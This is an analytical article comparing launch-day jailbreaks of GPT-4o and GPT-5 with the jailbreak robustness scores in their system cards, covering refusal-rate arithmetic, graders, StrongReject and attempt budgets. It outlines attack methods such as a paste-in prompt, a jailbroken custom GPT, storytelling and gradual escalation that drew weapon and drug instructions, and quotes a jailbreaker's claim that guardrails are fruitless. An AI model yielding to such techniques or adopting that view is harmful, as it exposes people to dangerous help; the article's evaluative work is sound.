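# Launch-day jailbreaks of GPT, Claude and Gemini models and the robustness figures in their system cards

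## What a robustness figure measures and what a public jailbreak shows

Developers train large language models to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for violence, fraud or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give that help anyway. It may use a fictional story, an unusual encoding or a slow approach over many messages. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (Google calls it a "model card"), which reports the company's safety tests and describes its safeguards. Most cards from the large developers include scores for resistance to jailbreaks, often very high ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of the model scores above 99% in every category of the jailbreak test. Yet within hours or days of a big release, somebody outside the company usually announces a jailbreak.

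Many of these announcements come from hobbyists who post under pseudonyms on social media, the best known being Pliny the Liberator. Their evidence is usually a screenshot or a short excerpt, and they say little about how many tries the jailbreak took. Others come from security firms that sell red teaming, which means organised attempts to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix the faults. Breaking a famous model quickly is good advertising for these firms, which is a reason to read their methods closely but not to disbelieve their results. Some of these firms also work for the developers. Gray Swan, for example, ran attack tests on GPT-5 for OpenAI.

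Governments also employ testers. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour.

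### How developers compute a refusal rate

The usual test starts with a fixed list of harmful requests. Testers insert each request into a jailbreak text that already circulates, send the result to the model and save the answer. A second model, the grader, checks each answer against the developer's content policy and labels it unsafe or not. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives no unsafe answer:

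refusal rate = 1 − (unsafe answers ÷ test prompts)

A model that gives five unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts has a refusal rate of 99.5%. In its system cards, OpenAI calls this score not_unsafe and writes it as 0.995. Researchers who study attacks usually report the opposite, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce an unsafe answer.

"Refusal" is a slightly loose term here. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to help as far as the content policy allows, so a model can pass the test by refusing a dangerous question or by answering it in safe, general terms.

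A robustness figure depends heavily on which requests are tested. In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 0.99 on the standard set of harmful requests and 0.713 on a set it had built to be harder. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI considered the standard set too easy to be informative and planned to stop publishing scores on it.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much. A static test uses a fixed list of prompts, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's answers, often over several turns, as a persistent person would. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried both on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A search program that rewrote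 its prompts based on the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests. These rates are not directly comparable, because Franco counted each disguise as a separate attempt and each whole search as one. But even if every success with a disguise had been on a different request, the six together would have worked on only about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

Developers also choose which parts of a system to test. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their protections as layers, OpenAI in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model layer is the model's own trained refusals. Around it are safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch the conversation and block dangerous requests or answers, along with monitoring and account controls. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only the model layer, and OpenAI adds that its classifiers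 make the finished product much harder to jailbreak. Such scores can therefore understate how well the finished product is protected.

The grader also introduces errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured attack success rate as the sum of two terms: the true success rate times the share of successes that the grader catches, and the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly flags. When few attacks succeed, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the safe answers. The measured rate is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Conversely, a grader that misses most unsafe answers will give a poor model an excellent score.

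*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human judgments on two collections of answers. The best agreed with the humans 92% of the time on one collection and 95% on the other. Those collections contain many borderline answers, so agreement on plain refusals is presumably higher. Still, a third decimal place in a refusal rate deserves little weight unless the developer also reports its grader's error rate.

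### The StrongReject benchmark

The cards for o1, GPT-5 and other OpenAI models report a jailbreak test called StrongReject. It is named after a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a standard way to score the answers, that Souly, Lu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Their work began with an attempt to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4. Other researchers had reported a 43% success rate from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not refuse the translated requests, but its answers were mostly too vague or incoherent to help.

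Many earlier graders could not distinguish these outcomes. Some just searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages on which models have little training data and sent them to three small open models. A phrase-matching grader put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, while a grader that used StrongReject's scoring instructions put it at 2.7%. The researchers read one model's final answers themselves and found that 31 of the 50 were just the request translated back into English.

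The StrongReject benchmark contains 313 forbidden requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the leading models refused when asked directly and that had a checkable answer. Their grader is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

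score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal sets the whole score to zero. An answer that complies but has no substance also scores zero, because it gets the minimum rating for both specificity and conviction. An answer with a middling 3 for specificity and a 5 for conviction scores 0.75. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 request-and-answer pairs and took the median rating for each. On average, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongReject's grader overstated it by 0.01.

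Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that best overcame a model's unwillingness tended to make it less competent, which is one reason so many apparent successes produce nothing useful. They applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse, and its scores fell most under the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals. The usefulness of the answer matters because an attacker who wants working code gains nothing from a model that agrees to write it but can no longer program.

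A person with internet access could write a good answer to any StrongReject request within an hour. Souly and colleagues required this so that publishing the answers would do no damage. A high score for an attack therefore shows that the model gave real information, but it does not show uplift, the help a jailbroken answer gives an attacker beyond existing tools and public information. Uplift is one of the things Anthropic tried to rate in the severity scale for jailbreaks it proposed in 2026. Souly and colleagues also state that the benchmark's 313 prompts are too few for a definitive measure of a model's robustness, and they recommend larger tests alongside it.

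Robustness figures also depend heavily on how evaluators average over attacks. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak techniques on GPT-4o, and only two scored above 0.5. The best single technique scored 0.74, but an attacker who picked the most effective technique for each request would have averaged 0.95. GPT-4o therefore looks fairly robust if the score is a mean over all 37 techniques, but very vulnerable if it counts only the best technique for each request.

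OpenAI has used the name StrongREJECT for two different tests, neither of which is the benchmark that Souly and colleagues published. For o1, OpenAI scored the model's safety against the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt, which is close to a worst case. For GPT-5, it described no such selection. It inserted known jailbreaks into its own harmful requests and judged the answers with its own policy graders, without the published benchmark's ratings for specificity and conviction. Policy graders may be stricter in one respect, since they can fail an answer that is offensive but useless. Overall, though, the GPT-5 test looks easier than the o1 test.

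### A rate and an existence proof

A refusal rate estimates how often a model fails on one chosen set of prompts. A public jailbreak is what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. It shows that at least one prompt gets through, and it may expose a fault the company had not thought to test for. It does not show how often attacks succeed, because a reader cannot tell how many prompts failed before the one in the screenshot.

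A high robustness score is compatible with a public jailbreak. A score of 99.5% means the model failed on five of every thousand prompts. If each independent try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 0.5%, that is about 39% after 100 tries and over 99% after 1,000, which a few dozen enthusiasts can make in an evening. Real tries are not independent, because failures cluster on particular requests and wordings and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The formula therefore illustrates the effect of persistence but does not give a reliable forecast.

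Nguyen and colleagues observed the effect directly in Llama 2, an older open model. In their baseline run, it gave no successful answer to any of 50 plainly worded harmful requests. When they sent each request 100 times, still without a jailbreak, the stricter grader found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some outputs were incoherent and the grader had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request, but repeating the requests clearly increased the share that succeeded.

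Ignoring the number of tries can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published claim that one method beat another by 89% to 31% against a Llama 2 model. The first method had generated 392 answers per request and kept the best, while the second had generated one. To be useful, a figure should therefore be reported with its attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker is allowed before the model counts as having resisted. In the adaptive part of its GPT-6 Astra tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful at a budget of n only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

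The developers acknowledge that breaks exist. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it suspects no provider can achieve perfect jailbreak resistance at present, and that narrow jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry. One more narrow break therefore adds little to what the company has already conceded. A single jailbreak can refute a stronger claim, such as that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, but only if it is universal itself. Some of the public disputes arise because the two sides define "jailbreak" differently. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) says that companies tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers apply it to any output that the developer meant to block.

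### What has to match

A jailbreak can contradict a published robustness figure only if both involve the same product, kind of harm, kind of attack and number of tries.

The product here means the same model version with the same safeguards. A jailbreak of the bare model is not evidence that the classifiers failed. If a jailbreak works on the full product, it got past safeguards that a model-only figure doesn't cover.

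The kind of harm matters because developers guard some subjects far more heavily than others. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

A score on known, single-message jailbreaks does not predict how well a model will resist a new technique or an attack spread over twenty turns.

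A robustness figure based on one try per prompt can be accurate even if a jailbreak succeeds on the two-hundredth try. To contradict the figure, a jailbreaker would have to publish failures as well as successes, so that readers can calculate the success rate for the number of tries per prompt that the developer used.

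## GPT-4o, May 2024: broken on the day of release, documented months later

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model accepts text, images and audio, and OpenAI offered it to both free and paying ChatGPT users. VentureBeat (2024) put the launch at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time. At 2:29 p.m. that day, Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o on X.

The post contained a block of text that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT would then write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray, which it otherwise declined to do. Neither is very dangerous, but the jailbreak worked in ChatGPT itself, so it got past whatever filters OpenAI ran around the model as well as the model's own refusals. VentureBeat did not report the number of attempts.

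### Who Pliny is

VentureBeat interviewed Pliny by direct message soon afterwards and agreed not to ask for a real name. The account then went by "Pliny the Prompter", after Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist. Pliny said they had started jailbreaking language models about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. VentureBeat also reported that Pliny founded a Discord community for jailbreakers in May 2023, a year before GPT-4o's release, so one of the two dates must be wrong. The community began as a handful of friends who challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions from chatbots they had built. By the time of the interview, Pliny had jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as OpenAI, and was earning a living from contract work that included some red teaming.

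Pliny said they disliked being told they could not do something and enjoyed beating companies with far more money and staff. Pliny also wanted to persuade people that "guardrails and content filters are relatively fruitless endeavors" and that developers would do better to remove them. Pliny argued that the restrictions also block useful things, such as humour and medical or financial analysis, and that lifting them would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Someone with these views has more reason to publicise successes than to count failures.

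Pliny said they explore how a new model behaves before trying to break it, and called themselves "obsessively persistent". They named GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak. The hardest were products that restrict what a user can enter or run a strict filter that wipes the whole conversation. This fits the distinction between the model and the whole system, since Pliny found the safeguards around a model harder to get past than the model's own refusals.

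Pliny said that AI companies had been in touch and were impressed, and reported receiving warnings but never a ban. Pliny defended jailbreaking as a public service because it exposes faults that companies can fix. Pliny's way of publishing weakens this defence, because security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to repair it, whereas Pliny gave everyone the working text at once. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks of new models in 2026.

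### Godmode

On 29 May, sixteen days after the launch, Pliny released "Godmode GPT", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and can share with other people. It had a jailbreak built in, so visitors needed no skill and did not have to paste anything. Pliny announced that it got around "most guardrails", while Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) credited it with bypassing all of them. The screenshots showed instructions for making an illegal drug and an incendiary weapon, a more serious kind of harm than the launch-day examples.

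Godmode is better evidence than a screenshot because people other than its author used it. Reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, tried it while it was still available. According to BGR, it helped them with making a drug and starting a car without the key. One fixed set-up therefore worked for different people and on several unrelated requests, which makes it closer to a universal jailbreak than the post of 13 May.

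These reports include neither a count of the requests that Godmode refused nor an expert check of whether the instructions would have worked. Souly and colleagues found that jailbroken answers are often less useful than they look. BGR added that a reader could probably have found the same information online, only more slowly, so the uplift was probably small.

OpenAI removed Godmode within hours. The company told Futurism that it was aware of the custom GPT and had taken action because of a policy violation.

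### What OpenAI had published

*Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch post, described safety in general terms. OpenAI said it had filtered the training data and refined the model's behaviour after training. It also said that more than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology, bias and misinformation, had red-teamed the model. OpenAI promised a system card later. The post gave no refusal rate or jailbreak score, so Pliny's jailbreak did not contradict any robustness figure available on launch day.

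The post did contain risk ratings from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. The framework covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was no higher than "medium" in any of these areas. The scorecard that now accompanies the post lists "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

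This jailbreak did not undermine those ratings. OpenAI rated the model both with and without its safety measures, and the two sets of ratings were identical. Its rule was to release only models rated medium or lower with the safety measures in place. A jailbreak can at most remove those measures, and OpenAI had already rated the unprotected model at a level it was willing to release. Challenging the ratings would have required evidence that GPT-4o was more capable than OpenAI believed, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and neither the launch-day post nor Godmode came close to providing it.

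The ratings also did not cover explicit lyrics, drug recipes or car theft. OpenAI had told the public that it trained the model to behave safely on everyday harms like these, but not how often the training worked. It had not claimed that the model could not be jailbroken, though Pliny's post was a fair answer to anyone who had understood it that way.

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. It dealt mainly with the new voice mode. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model from early March to late June, so testing continued for about six weeks after the text version went public.

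The card did include refusal rates for text. OpenAI converted its existing tests of harmful requests to speech to check that refusals learned in text carried over to voice. In the main comparison, the model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio. An appendix listed a text score of 0.99 for the version of GPT-4o then in use, with category scores from 0.95 for sexual content involving minors to a perfect score for violent crime. OpenAI did not explain why the two text figures differ.

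The card reported no test of GPT-4o against text jailbreaks. For text and images, OpenAI said it had found no new risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4, and it listed robustness to attacks among the topics it hoped others would explore further. The 0.99 does not conflict with the launch-day jailbreak, because it describes how the model handled a standard set of harmful requests, and Pliny had used a prompt designed to get around that behaviour.

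### The first jailbreak scores

OpenAI published jailbreak scores for GPT-4o on 12 September 2024, four months after the launch, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It compared the new model with GPT-4o, whose weak results made o1-preview look good. On StrongReject, where a higher score means more resistance to jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84.

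OpenAI tested GPT-4o again for the system card of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The card describes four sets of jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). The first contains jailbreaks OpenAI found in real ChatGPT conversations. The second combines publicly known jailbreaks with OpenAI's standard harmful requests. The third is StrongReject. The fourth contains attacks by human red teamers that Scale, a company that supplies data for AI training, collected and judged to be high harm.

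| Test | GPT-4o, September 2024 | GPT-4o, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.990 | 1 |
| Harder set of harmful requests | 0.714 | 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT use | not reported | 1 |
| Known jailbreaks added to standard requests | not reported | 1 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.770 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject | 0.220 | 0.37 |

In January 2025, the same model scored 1 on two jailbreak tests and 0.37 on another. Most of the difference probably comes from the StrongReject scoring that OpenAI also used for o1, called goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. Suppose a tester tries 40 techniques on one request and three of them get a fully unsafe answer. The model has resisted 37 of 40, so an ordinary average would be 0.925. Goodness@0.1 counts only the four most effective techniques, of which the model resisted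 one, so the score is 0.25. The four most effective techniques may be different for the next request. A model that resists most attacks, as Souly and colleagues had found GPT-4o did, can therefore still get a low score.

The choice of attacks probably matters too. OpenAI had already seen the jailbreaks from its own ChatGPT traffic and could train the model to resist them, so a perfect score on them mainly shows that old attacks no longer worked. OpenAI did not publish an ordinary average for StrongReject, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the scoring method and how much from the attacks.

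Some human results lie between these extremes. In January 2025, Gray Swan let people try to jailbreak GPT-4o and several newer models in a public contest. The average success rate against GPT-4o was 4.0%. An answer counted as a success only if it triggered OpenAI's own moderation system and a second classifier found either complete, actionable steps or other harmful content in it. At that rate, if tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 17 tries.

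These scores may not describe the version of GPT-4o that Pliny broke. OpenAI kept updating the model under the same name, and it warned in the o3-mini card that its comparison figures came from the latest version. Between the two rounds of tests, it had also trained GPT-4o to put its own and developers' instructions ahead of users'. The September figures may also come from a later version than the one released in May. GPT-4o later served as a baseline for GPT-5 in August 2025, both in OpenAI's card and in a comparison by the security firm SPLX.

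### What the fixes fixed

VentureBeat wrote that the launch-day prompt worked until OpenAI patched it. Pliny told the outlet that, to their knowledge, neither OpenAI nor any other company had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks. When people reported that one had stopped working, Pliny said, a few more tries or a couple of changed words usually made it work again. This is a boast from an interested party, but it is plausible because a model's answers vary between tries, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a jailbreak has been patched.

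Deleting Godmode was an even narrower measure. A custom GPT is a set of instructions stored on OpenAI's website, so anyone who had saved the underlying prompt, including Pliny, could still paste it into an ordinary conversation. OpenAI described the removal as enforcement of its policies and did not say that it had changed the model. The deletion did take a ready-made tool away from people who lacked the skill to build their own.

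Godmode may be evidence that the first patch was narrow. Its screenshots had the same odd style of writing that the launch-day prompt asked for, which suggests that the two were related. If OpenAI patched that prompt before 29 May, a closely related one still worked afterwards. VentureBeat did not date the patch, so the order of events is uncertain.

OpenAI also responded to jailbreaks that researchers reported through formal channels. CERT/CC, which publishes notices about software flaws, described a different jailbreak of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and wrote that OpenAI had mitigated it. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder for disclosing it. But the notice doesn't establish whether a reworded version still works. To show that a weakness is gone, a developer would have to try many variants of the attack before and after the repair, with the same limit on attempts, and publish both success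 rates. OpenAI published no such comparison for Pliny's prompts.

The nearest substitute is the change in GPT-4o's scores between September 2024 and January 2025. On the human-written jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers fell from 23% to 3%. On StrongReject, where a few successful techniques are enough to ruin the score, GPT-4o rose only from 0.22 to 0.37 out of 1. OpenAI may have changed the tests as well as the model in those months, so the comparison is rough. The scores suggest that GPT-4o became much better at resisting particular attacks but remained weak against an attacker who could choose among them.

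## GPT-5, August 2025: scores above 99% and breaks within a day

OpenAI released GPT-5 and its system card on 7 August 2025, so this time the jailbreak scores were public before the first jailbreak. By the next day, at least three security companies claimed that GPT-5 had given them instructions for making explosive devices, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025). One of them, SPLX, called the model "nearly unusable" for businesses, and some news outlets reported that the model had failed 89% of the time.

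GPT-5 is a name for several models. In ChatGPT, a router sends easy questions to a fast model (gpt-5-main in the system card) and harder ones to a model that reasons before it answers (gpt-5-thinking). In the API, which outside developers use to connect their software to the models, "gpt-5" means the reasoning model and "gpt-5-chat-latest" means ChatGPT's fast model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI scored the two models separately and got quite different results, so it matters which one a jailbreak worked on.

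### The jailbreak table

OpenAI ran its StrongReject test of known jailbreaks on both models and compared each with the model it replaced. The scores are refusal rates, so higher is better.

| Harmful requests about | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
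| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

Only the reasoning model scored above 99%. It failed on at most one prompt in 200, while the fast model, gpt-5-main, failed on about one in 15 prompts about non-violent crime. On violence, the fast model failed about 50 times as often as the reasoning model. OpenAI's description of gpt-5-main as close to parity with GPT-4o is fair, though gpt-5-main scored slightly lower in three of the four categories.

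OpenAI did not state how many prompts it used, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.995 and 0.999 really differ. It described only its older test of plain harmful requests as "relatively saturated", but the jailbreak test also left little room for improvement, since o3 had already scored at least 0.985 in every category.

OpenAI replaced the saturated test with one that uses long conversations modelled on real ChatGPT traffic, with no jailbreak added. On this test, GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual answers low in severity, and OpenAI noted that its smaller o4-mini model did about as badly on threatening hate speech, scoring 0.724. Readers of the system card could see on launch day that the fast model failed roughly a quarter of the prompts in one category.

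### What testers broke before the release

OpenAI reported that over 400 outside red teamers spent more than 5,000 hours on testing, an average of about 12 hours each. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the same sentence of the system card with 9,000 hours, but a spokesperson gave SC Media a figure of about 5,000, so OpenAI may have corrected an early version of the card.

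In one campaign, 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They talked to GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 side by side without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons. This result is only relative to o3. The testers found potential jailbreaks, often by posing as an authority or as somebody with a legitimate safety need, but OpenAI did not report how often these worked.

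Microsoft's red team also tested the reasoning model, in the largest of these efforts. More than 70 of its experts spent several weeks on it, and automated tools brought the total to almost a million hostile conversations across 18 kinds of harm. The team found the model highly resistant to generic jailbreaks sent in a single message. Attacks tailored to the model and spread over several turns occasionally succeeded, but the team said they took a lot of effort and generally produced harms of moderate severity, comparable to those from existing models.

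Microsoft's public statement on launch day was shorter and more flattering. Microsoft said the reasoning model had "one of the strongest AI safety profiles among prior OpenAI models" and left out the successful multi-turn attacks. Microsoft had a commercial interest too, since it announced the same day that it was putting GPT-5 into its own products.

The most detailed evidence concerns biological weapons. OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5's reasoning model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could and added two monitors. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answers in those conversations are safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who keep asking for dangerous material.

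OpenAI tested these layers separately. Relying on its training alone, the model scored 0.921 on difficult prompts written by red teamers with relevant PhDs, and 0.957 on risky prompts resembling real traffic. Both scores are well below the figures in the jailbreak table. The second monitor caught about 84% of dangerous answers in a deliberately hard set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed.

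Outside testers then attacked the model, the monitors or both:

- Nineteen red teamers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days on the API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks, one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that the second monitor would have blocked all three.
- Participants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI checked 60 of them and found that the monitor would have stopped 58. It put the other two down to grading errors.
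- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, worked for 80 hours. It found a technique that got past some of the layers, and a possible way past the monitoring that badly degraded the answers.
- The UK AI Security Institute, with access to details of the safeguards that the public does not have, found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals without making it less capable. One of them got past every layer.

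OpenAI wrote in the card that it was still patching that last jailbreak. It argued that anyone developing the same attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the attack would fail. OpenAI also acknowledged that outsiders might find more universal jailbreaks after the release.

By launch day, OpenAI had acknowledged that skilled people could get past the model's own refusals and that one team had defeated the whole system's safeguards in biology, its most heavily guarded subject. The biology monitors would not have stopped the public jailbreaks that followed, which were about firebombs and other bombs. The monitors also covered only the reasoning models, not gpt-5-main.

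### How many tries a score of 0.995 allows

If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries at a score of 0.995 would be 1 − 0.995^n. The best and worst scores of each GPT-5 model give:

| Score | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 500 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (reasoning model, best) | 1% | 10% | 39% | 693 |
| 0.995 (reasoning model, worst) | 5% | 39% | 92% | 139 |
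| 0.978 (fast model, best) | 20% | 89% | over 99% | 32 |
| 0.934 (fast model, worst) | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | about 10 |

The two models' scores look similar side by side, but an attacker would notice the difference immediately. One person could make ten attempts during a short break, while 139 would take an afternoon or a simple script.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that this formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty. Such differences lower the chance of success for an attacker who keeps repeating one request. If 990 of 1,000 test prompts never work and the other ten work half the time, the average success rate is 0.5%, which gives a score of 0.995. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because the prompt is probably one of the 990. The formula would put the chance above 99%.

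Real requests are less extreme than this, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out a version for the cases in between. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α ÷ (α + β). When β is fairly large, the share of requests that an attacker breaks within N tries each comes out at approximately:

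share broken = 1 − (β ÷ (β + N))^α

When α is small, many requests are almost unbreakable, so the share broken rises slowly with extra tries. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 in one of their simulations. With β = 80, that gives an average success rate of 0.5%, the same as for a score of 0.995. The share of requests broken is then 28% after 100 tries and 55% after 500, while the simple formula gives 39% and 92%. Nobody has published the right α for GPT-5, so these numbers only show how large the correction could be.

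Feng and colleagues tested the method by using 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that which of two attacks is more effective can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, one attack was less effective than another on the first try but more effective by the fifteenth.

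Other features of real attempts help the attacker. People learn from each refusal, and launch-day jailbreakers can choose any subject. If a model refuses to give drug recipes, they can ask about firebombs instead, and they need only one success to post. They may also use a technique that OpenAI's test did not include.

In a public demonstration, I expect these advantages to outweigh the effect of unequal difficulty, so the table above probably understates how quickly a determined group can jailbreak a model. Gray Swan's contest supports this. Its human attackers succeeded on about one attempt in 100 against the reasoning model, roughly twice the worst failure rate in OpenAI's jailbreak table, although their attacks were about biology and different graders judged them.

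### NeuralTrust and Tenable: a few messages each

NeuralTrust sells red teaming and AI gateways, which are filters between a company's users and a model. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes how the firm got GPT-5 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. The researchers used Echo Chamber, a method that places harmless-looking material early in a conversation and then gets the model to build on its own previous answers. They added a survival story so that no message openly asked for anything forbidden. By SC Media's count, the attack took three user messages.

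Jordà acknowledges that the researchers worked by hand, tried only one objective on GPT-5 and observed one successful instance. The post describes the results as qualitative and doesn't include a count of failures. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes NeuralTrust as referring to "controlled trials", which makes the work sound more extensive than it was.

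NeuralTrust's target was gpt-5-chat, the fast model from ChatGPT, so the relevant scores are those in the gpt-5-main column. gpt-5-main scored 0.948 on violence. At that rate, an attacker using only old, known jailbreaks would have an even chance of succeeding within 13 tries. One success is therefore unsurprising, and it does not contradict the reasoning model's score of 0.999, since NeuralTrust did not report testing that model.

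The security company Tenable (2025) also announced a jailbreak within 24 hours, and it too obtained instructions for an explosive. According to SC Media, its researchers posed as a student interested in the history of the Molotov cocktail, asked for a little more detail each time, and got a recipe in four messages. This resembles Crescendo, an established technique of gradual escalation.

These conversations are better evidence about OpenAI's new training method than about its scores. The method, called safe completions, bases safety training on the model's answer instead of the user's request. OpenAI adopted it because models trained to either help or refuse were brittle when users hid their intentions. The survival story and the history lesson both hid the user's intention, and the reported answers contained the kind of detail that the method should have kept out. OpenAI had claimed only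 an improvement over o3, so two failures do not disprove the claim, but they do show that the method could fail in the situation it was designed for.

The breaks also seem to conflict with Microsoft's finding that successful multi-turn attacks take a lot of effort, since the successful conversations took only three or four messages. But that count excludes failed attempts, and NeuralTrust attacked the weaker model. The breaks are consistent with Microsoft's findings on severity, because Molotov cocktails are old and widely described, so the uplift was small.

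### SPLX: a score of 11

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports a much larger test, with more than 1,000 attack scenarios covering security, safety, trustworthiness and "business alignment". The firm ran them against GPT-5 with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation), with a short safety instruction, and with a "hardened" prompt from its own product. It compared the results with GPT-4o's. The scores, rounded here, run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

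| Model and category | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, overall | 11 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-5, security | 2 | 43 | 55 |
| GPT-5, safety | 14 | 57 | 52 |
| GPT-5, business alignment | 2 | 43 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, overall | 29 | 81 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, security | 82 | 52 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 20 | 95 | 98 |
| GPT-4o, business alignment | 0 | 72 | 99 |

The 89% figure is 100 minus the overall score of 11, and does not appear in SPLX's post. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that the model failed 89% of the time, and did the same subtraction for the other configurations and for GPT-4o. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* called the figure a "jailbreak success rate", which is wrong because the overall score also covers things quite different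 from jailbreaks.

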